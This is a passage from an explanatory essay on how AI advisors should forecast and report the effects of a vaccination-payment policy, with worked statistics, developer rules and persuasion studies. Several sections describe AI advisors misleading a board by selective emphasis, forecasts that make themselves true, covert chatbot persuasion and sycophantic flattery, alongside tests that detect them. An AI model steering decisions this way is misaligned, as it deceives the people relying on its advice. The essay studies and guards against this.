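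Another approach is to compare forecasters with one another. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions whose answers nobody will observe, and they mention the effects of policies as an example. Forecasters take turns and see all earlier forecasts. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each turn. When it closes, it uses the last forecast in place of the true answer and pays earlier forecasters for moving the estimate towards it. The final few forecasters get a flat fee.

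For example, the question might be whether the payment adds at least three points. If the estimate stands at 50%, a forecaster moves it to 60%, and the last forecast is 70%, the forecaster earns

0.7 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.061

If the last forecast is 40%, the same forecaster loses 0.061. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy when everyone else is honest, provided the forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have independent evidence. AI advisors trained on much the same text would not have independent evidence. If that text overstates the effect of payments, the last advisor's forecast will probably do the same, and the market will reward the other advisors for sharing the error.

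### Randomising part of a real policy

An authority that can't run a full trial can often randomize part of its plan. If it has enough nurses to start the payment scheme in only five of its 20 districts each month, it can choose the order by lottery and compare the districts that have started with those still waiting. Districts in a slump are then no more likely than others to start early.

With only twenty districts, the estimate will be imprecise. After two months, ten districts pay and ten don't. If uptake varies between districts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the comparison is 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends more than 4 points either side of the estimate. That is too wide to tell whether a forecast gain of 4 points was more accurate than a forecast gain of 6. Comparing each district with its own earlier uptake would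 narrow the interval if some districts consistently have higher uptake than others.

People in the waiting districts may also put off vaccination because they know money is coming. If the payment raises vaccination by 5 points and waiting lowers it by 4, as in the earlier example, the comparison will show a gain of 9 points. The comparison ends once every district pays, so it can't measure long-term effects.

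If a policy has to cover everyone at once, the authority can randomise the timing instead, for example by tossing a coin each autumn to decide whether to pay. This produces only one result a year. After a decade with five paid and five unpaid autumns, and the same standard deviation from year to year, the standard error is still 3.2 points. By then, residents will also have learned to expect money in some years.

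### Withholding forecasts to test for influence

The authority can also randomise who sees a forecast. Otherwise, a forecast that made itself true looks just like an accurate one, as it did in the hospital that stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours.

As an extreme example, imagine a region where the share of residents who come exactly matches any published forecast between 50% and 90%, and is 65% if there is no forecast. An advisor that picks numbers in that range at random will have a perfect record as long as the authority publishes them all. If the authority withholds some at random, 65% of residents will come in those cases whatever the advisor predicted, and its errors will show.

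| Campaign | Forecast | Published? | Uptake | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 80% | 0 points |
| 2 | 55% | No | 65% | 10 points |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 60% | 0 points |
| 4 | 85% | No | 65% | 20 points |

Armstrong and O'Rourke hid answers during training to remove the incentive to manipulate people. Here the authority hides them to find out whether an existing advisor's record reflects foresight or influence. The authority should collect each forecast before drawing lots to decide which ones to withhold. If officials chose instead, they might hold back the embarrassing forecasts, and the two groups of campaigns would then differ in more than whether the forecast was withheld.

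A good advisor can still make large errors on withheld forecasts. In the running example, a good advisor that expects publication will answer 75% and miss by ten points whenever the authority withholds the forecast, because only 65% of residents then come. The authority should ask for two figures, one for each case, and grade each on the campaigns it applies to. An advisor that understands the residents will answer "75% if you publish this and 65% if you don't", while one that picks its figures at random will do badly on the second.

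The difference in uptake between campaigns with published forecasts and those with withheld forecasts also measures how much the forecast influences residents. If uptake varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 4 points for other reasons, running five campaigns of each kind would measure a ten-point influence with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Measuring a two-point influence with the same relative precision would require a standard error of about 0.5 points, which would take 125 campaigns of each kind.

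The result depends on who sees the forecast. If the authority withholds it from the newspapers but shows it to the director, who then opens more clinics, the forecast can still change uptake in the campaigns meant to show what happens without it. To rule this out, the authority also has to withhold the forecast from its own staff.

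## What an advisor should tell the person deciding

An advisor with a perfect record for accuracy can still mislead a board by its choice of which numbers it reports, because scoring rules, trials and withheld forecasts test only the numbers it gives.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose the authority's director asks about the 200-kronor payment and the advisor relies on the Swedish trial. It could answer in either of these ways:

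> A randomised trial found that this payment raised uptake by about 4 percentage points. It worked about equally well across social groups, and the gain was still there after 50 days.

> Each extra vaccination would cost 3,780 kronor, because about 95% of the money would go to people who would have come anyway. People may also hold out for money next time.

Both answers are accurate if the 100,000 residents respond like the Swedish participants and the payment deters nobody. But one makes the payment sound like a success, and the other makes it sound like a waste.

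An advisor can also mislead by leaving out an alternative. If opening clinics in the evening would add the same four points at half the cost (an invented figure), an advisor that compared only paying with not paying would steer the board towards the more expensive plan, even if the comparison were accurate. The time horizon matters too. In the earlier example of residents who come to expect payments, each extra vaccination costs 3,000 kronor if the advisor counts only the first campaign, but 15,000 if it counts both.

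OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, counts psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering a user. It also classes deliberately withholding information as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. No answer can include everything, so an advisor can use this as a test of what to include. The answer should mention the evening clinics because they could change the board's view of the payment, but it probably doesn't need to mention the design of the posters.

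A board can protect itself by listing the outcomes, alternatives and time period before it asks the advisor, as researchers do when they register a trial. It can also ask for the facts that count most against whichever plan looks best.

### Informing, recommending and persuading

An advisor *informs* when it gives forecasts and evidence and leaves the choice to the board. It *recommends* when it names the plan it considers best. It *persuades* when it chooses what to say based on what will move the board towards a plan. An advisor can persuade using only facts, so the board may not notice that it is being persuaded.

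A recommendation can prevent a board from making a mistake. The board that compared 59% with 66% would have rejected a payment that works, and an advisor that supplied only accurate conditional probabilities would not have stopped it. Recommending can also be more open than staying neutral. An advisor that favours a plan without saying so may reveal its preference only through the facts it chooses. If it recommends the plan, the board can question the recommendation.

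The argument against making a recommendation is that it gives the advisor's own values more weight. An advisor that recommends the payment at 3,780 kronor per extra vaccination has decided for the board that each one is worth at least that much. The board may also accept that judgment without much thought. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) reviews evidence that people often engage only superficially with AI advice and follow it even when it is wrong.

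Researchers have tried several ways to make people think harder. Some systems ask for the person's judgment before revealing the AI's, some present evidence for and against several options without choosing one, and others argue against the person's first decision. Tian and colleagues built a system that asks people for their reasons and then questions the weak points. In an experiment on predicting house prices, it reduced people's reliance on wrong AI predictions more than conventional explanations did. But people also ignored more of the correct predictions and found the task more mentally demanding. House prices have a right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how such questioning would affect a decision about values.

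An advisor can often leave the value judgment to the board by making a conditional recommendation, such as "Pay if an extra vaccination is worth more than 3,780 kronor to you." The advisor calculates the threshold, and the board decides whether an extra vaccination is worth more than that. This is harder when a plan also affects queues, fairness or trust, because the board would need to weigh each of them against uptake.

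### Forethought's draft rules

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes text that developers could add to the documents describing how their models should behave. The author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative.

In the draft, the AI is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should recommend a plan if the user asks for a recommendation and has given enough context. It should point out options the user has missed and, when the stakes are unusually high, ask whether the user should decide so quickly or alone. If it disagrees, it should briefly explain why, then normally help anyway. The draft suggests that the AI avoid becoming tiresome by considering whether the user would be grateful for the challenge, now or in hindsight.

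The author wrote four scenarios and compared the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the answers the author would have wanted.

| Who asks | What the author wanted | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company, deciding whether to pause development after safety warnings | Suggest other options, question the process and point out likely biases | Mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned the process |
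| Senate aide, choosing which health bills to prioritise | Mention openly that an unglamorous pandemic bill could matter enormously | A couple mentioned the bill's impact, but only in passing |
| OpenAI executive, dividing computing power among teams | Question whether to settle this in a rushed meeting | Gave opinionated, detailed analysis and asked too few questions |
| Product manager who wants a change of career | Ask what is behind the wish, and mention work that benefits others | Did reasonably well, but with less emphasis on both than the author wanted |

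This is one person's assessment of four prompts, and it doesn't show that the preferred answers lead to better decisions. The complaint about missing context still applies to "if" questions, because an advisor that immediately forecasts the effect of "pay 200 kronor" has to guess whether the money comes in cash or as a tax credit.

The draft also tells the AI not to push users towards any view, which is in tension with telling it to have its own view of what is good for society and to raise important considerations that the user didn't ask about. In the Senate example, the advisor selectively emphasizes one bill out of about a dozen. The draft's safeguard is that the advisor openly says it is raising the point separately and doesn't pretend that the bill meets the aide's criteria. The aide can then discount the point, though it may still influence her.

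### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of its rules in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about their uncertainty and to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

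*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows a model to raise consequences the user has overlooked, such as the likely regret after sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An advisor following this rule could warn the authority that residents may wait for money next year. But it couldn't leave the payment out of its comparison just because it expected the board to reject the idea on reflection.

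These rules don't guarantee that an authority gets a neutral advisor. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell them to take a side, and in the 2025 rules OpenAI acknowledged that users may not know when this has happened. An authority that buys its advisor from a contractor should therefore ask to see the instructions the contractor gave it. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

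*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it to train them. A separate guide to the document lists its standards of honesty, which include being calibrated, not manipulating people and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberate vagueness to escape controversy. An advisor that forecast "somewhere between 40% and 90%" to avoid being wrong would fall short of that last standard.

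In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution leaves the limits on medical, legal and psychological advice to further guidelines and avoids discussing possible conflicts between loyalty to Anthropic and public trust. Such a conflict could arise if a government asked Claude about the effects of regulating AI companies more strictly.

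### How far an AI can move opinion

These rules matter because AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for an average of eight hours and could earn bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

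The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still did better by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when it had to reply about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

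The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come largely from supplying a lot of information quickly, which a thorough answer also does. The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, but a long, detailed reply that happened to favour one plan might sway a board in a similar way.

Persuasion is much weaker when the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Among participants whose chatbot had not argued with them before, a single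 openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. An authority that asks about a payment has already raised the subject, so a slanted advisor wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. In a smaller test closer to that situation, from the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

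None of these participants had to answer for a public decision. Board members have colleagues, budgets and other evidence to consider, so an advisor might influence them less.

### Flattering the plan's author

The person asking about a plan often proposed it, so a *sycophantic* advisor, one that tells users what they want to hear, may forecast too large an effect. A developer's rule against sycophancy doesn't always prevent it. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

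The director can test for flattery by asking about the same payment twice, calling it "my proposal" once and "a proposal I expect to reject" the other time. Suppose the advisor forecasts a gain of six points for the first description and four for the second. Residents respond to the money and don't know what the director thinks of it, so the two forecasts should match. The director should also compare the rest of the answers, because an advisor could give the same figure both times but mention the drawbacks only once.

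### The same advice for everyone

When many authorities use the same advisor, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose each forecast typically misses by two points. If 20 authorities use advisors with unrelated errors, the errors largely cancel out, and the average forecast misses by about 2 / √20 = 0.45 points. If all 20 use one advisor that makes the same error everywhere, the average also misses by two points.

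Advice can also become wrong because everyone follows it. Suppose 20 regions each have 100,000 eligible residents, a payment would bring in 5,000 more people per region, and the country has 50,000 spare doses. If one region pays, it gains five percentage points. If all 20 pay, the spare doses cover only half of the extra people, so the average gain is 2.5 points. An advisor that expects to give many regions the same answer should ask what the others plan to do, or give a separate forecast for all of them paying.

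In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that trustworthy advisors with shared, reliable methods could help governments cooperate, because each government would know that the others had heard similar advice. Goldhaber is mainly concerned with preventing runaway AI development, and offers scenarios instead of data. In the vaccine example, a shared advisor could propose that the regions take turns, in an order drawn by lot. That would stretch the supply of doses and leave some regions for comparison.

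### A complete answer

The director now asks what would happen if the authority offered 200 kronor for a first dose. The figures in this model answer are invented, except for the Swedish result.

> I understand the plan is to text all 100,000 unvaccinated residents aged 18 to 49 on 1 October, with no outbreak under way, and offer 200 kronor in cash at the clinic for a first dose. I estimate that 65% would be vaccinated within 30 days (80% range 58–72%), compared with 60% (54–66%) if the same text made no offer, a gain of 5 points (2–8). The payments would total about 13 million kronor, or 2,600 for each extra vaccination, though that could be as low as 1,700 or as high as 6,200. The offer is worth making if an extra vaccination is worth more to you than it costs. Evening clinics may be cheaper and are worth comparing. The 60% comes from your earlier campaigns, and the gain comes mainly from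 a Swedish randomised trial in which the same amount added about 4 points. Raising this to 5 is a judgment, based on more of your residents staying unvaccinated without the offer, which leaves more people to persuade. These figures assume that residents don't see a forecast, because high published forecasts seem to have encouraged people to come in your past campaigns. If you publish one, the figures most likely to come true are 75% with the offer and 65% without it, but only a few campaigns support this adjustment. You could test the estimated gain by randomly choosing 10,000 residents to get the text without the offer, which would mean about 500 fewer vaccinations. A gap between the groups of less than 2 points or more than 8 would count against the estimate, though the gap will be too large if people without the offer hear about it and wait. The forecast doesn't cover how residents will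 behave next autumn if they come to expect money, or whether paying people is right. It also doesn't use this month's bookings, and if those are unusually low, both uptake figures are probably too high.

The answer begins by restating the plan so that the director can correct any misunderstanding, such as the advisor assuming a payment when the director meant a tax credit. Both groups get the same text, so the gain measures only the effect of the money.

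The gain has its own row because the overlap between the two uptake ranges could wrongly suggest that the payment might easily do nothing. A bad season would lower uptake with or without the payment, so the advisor can be more confident about the difference than about either uptake figure. About one result in five should fall outside an 80% range, so a single result outside it is evidence against the forecast but doesn't prove it wrong.

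The advisor gives a cost and leaves the board to decide what a vaccination is worth. If the director asked for a recommendation, the advisor could make one and state the value it assumed for a vaccination. As Forethought's draft suggests, it also mentions the evening clinics and says openly that the director didn't ask about them.

If the advisor reports the Swedish result separately from its adjustment, the board can reject the adjustment. With a gain of four points, each extra vaccination would cost 3,200 kronor. An advisor with a record of forecasts for similar plans should include that record here.

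The answer gives separate figures for publication because the director may not have decided whether to publish. The test compares two groups because total uptake also depends on the season. Describing the test beforehand makes it harder for the advisor or the board to explain away a bad result. The final paragraph names the bookings because the director can look them up.

### When a shorter answer is better

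Many questions don't need this much detail. If a decision is inexpensive and easy to reverse, reading the full answer may be more trouble than making a mistake. A long list of caveats can also hide the one that matters, and a detailed reply may persuade people simply because it is detailed. A clinic manager who knows that the authority will pay needs only "prepare for 58,000 to 72,000 visits in October", because the comparison with not paying no longer affects the manager's work.

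If a director has one minute before a meeting, the advisor could write, "The offer would probably raise uptake from about 60% to 65%, compared with the same text without money. The gain could be from 2 to 8 percentage points. Each extra vaccination would probably cost about 2,600 kronor. If you plan to publish this, I'd recommend asking for a different figure."
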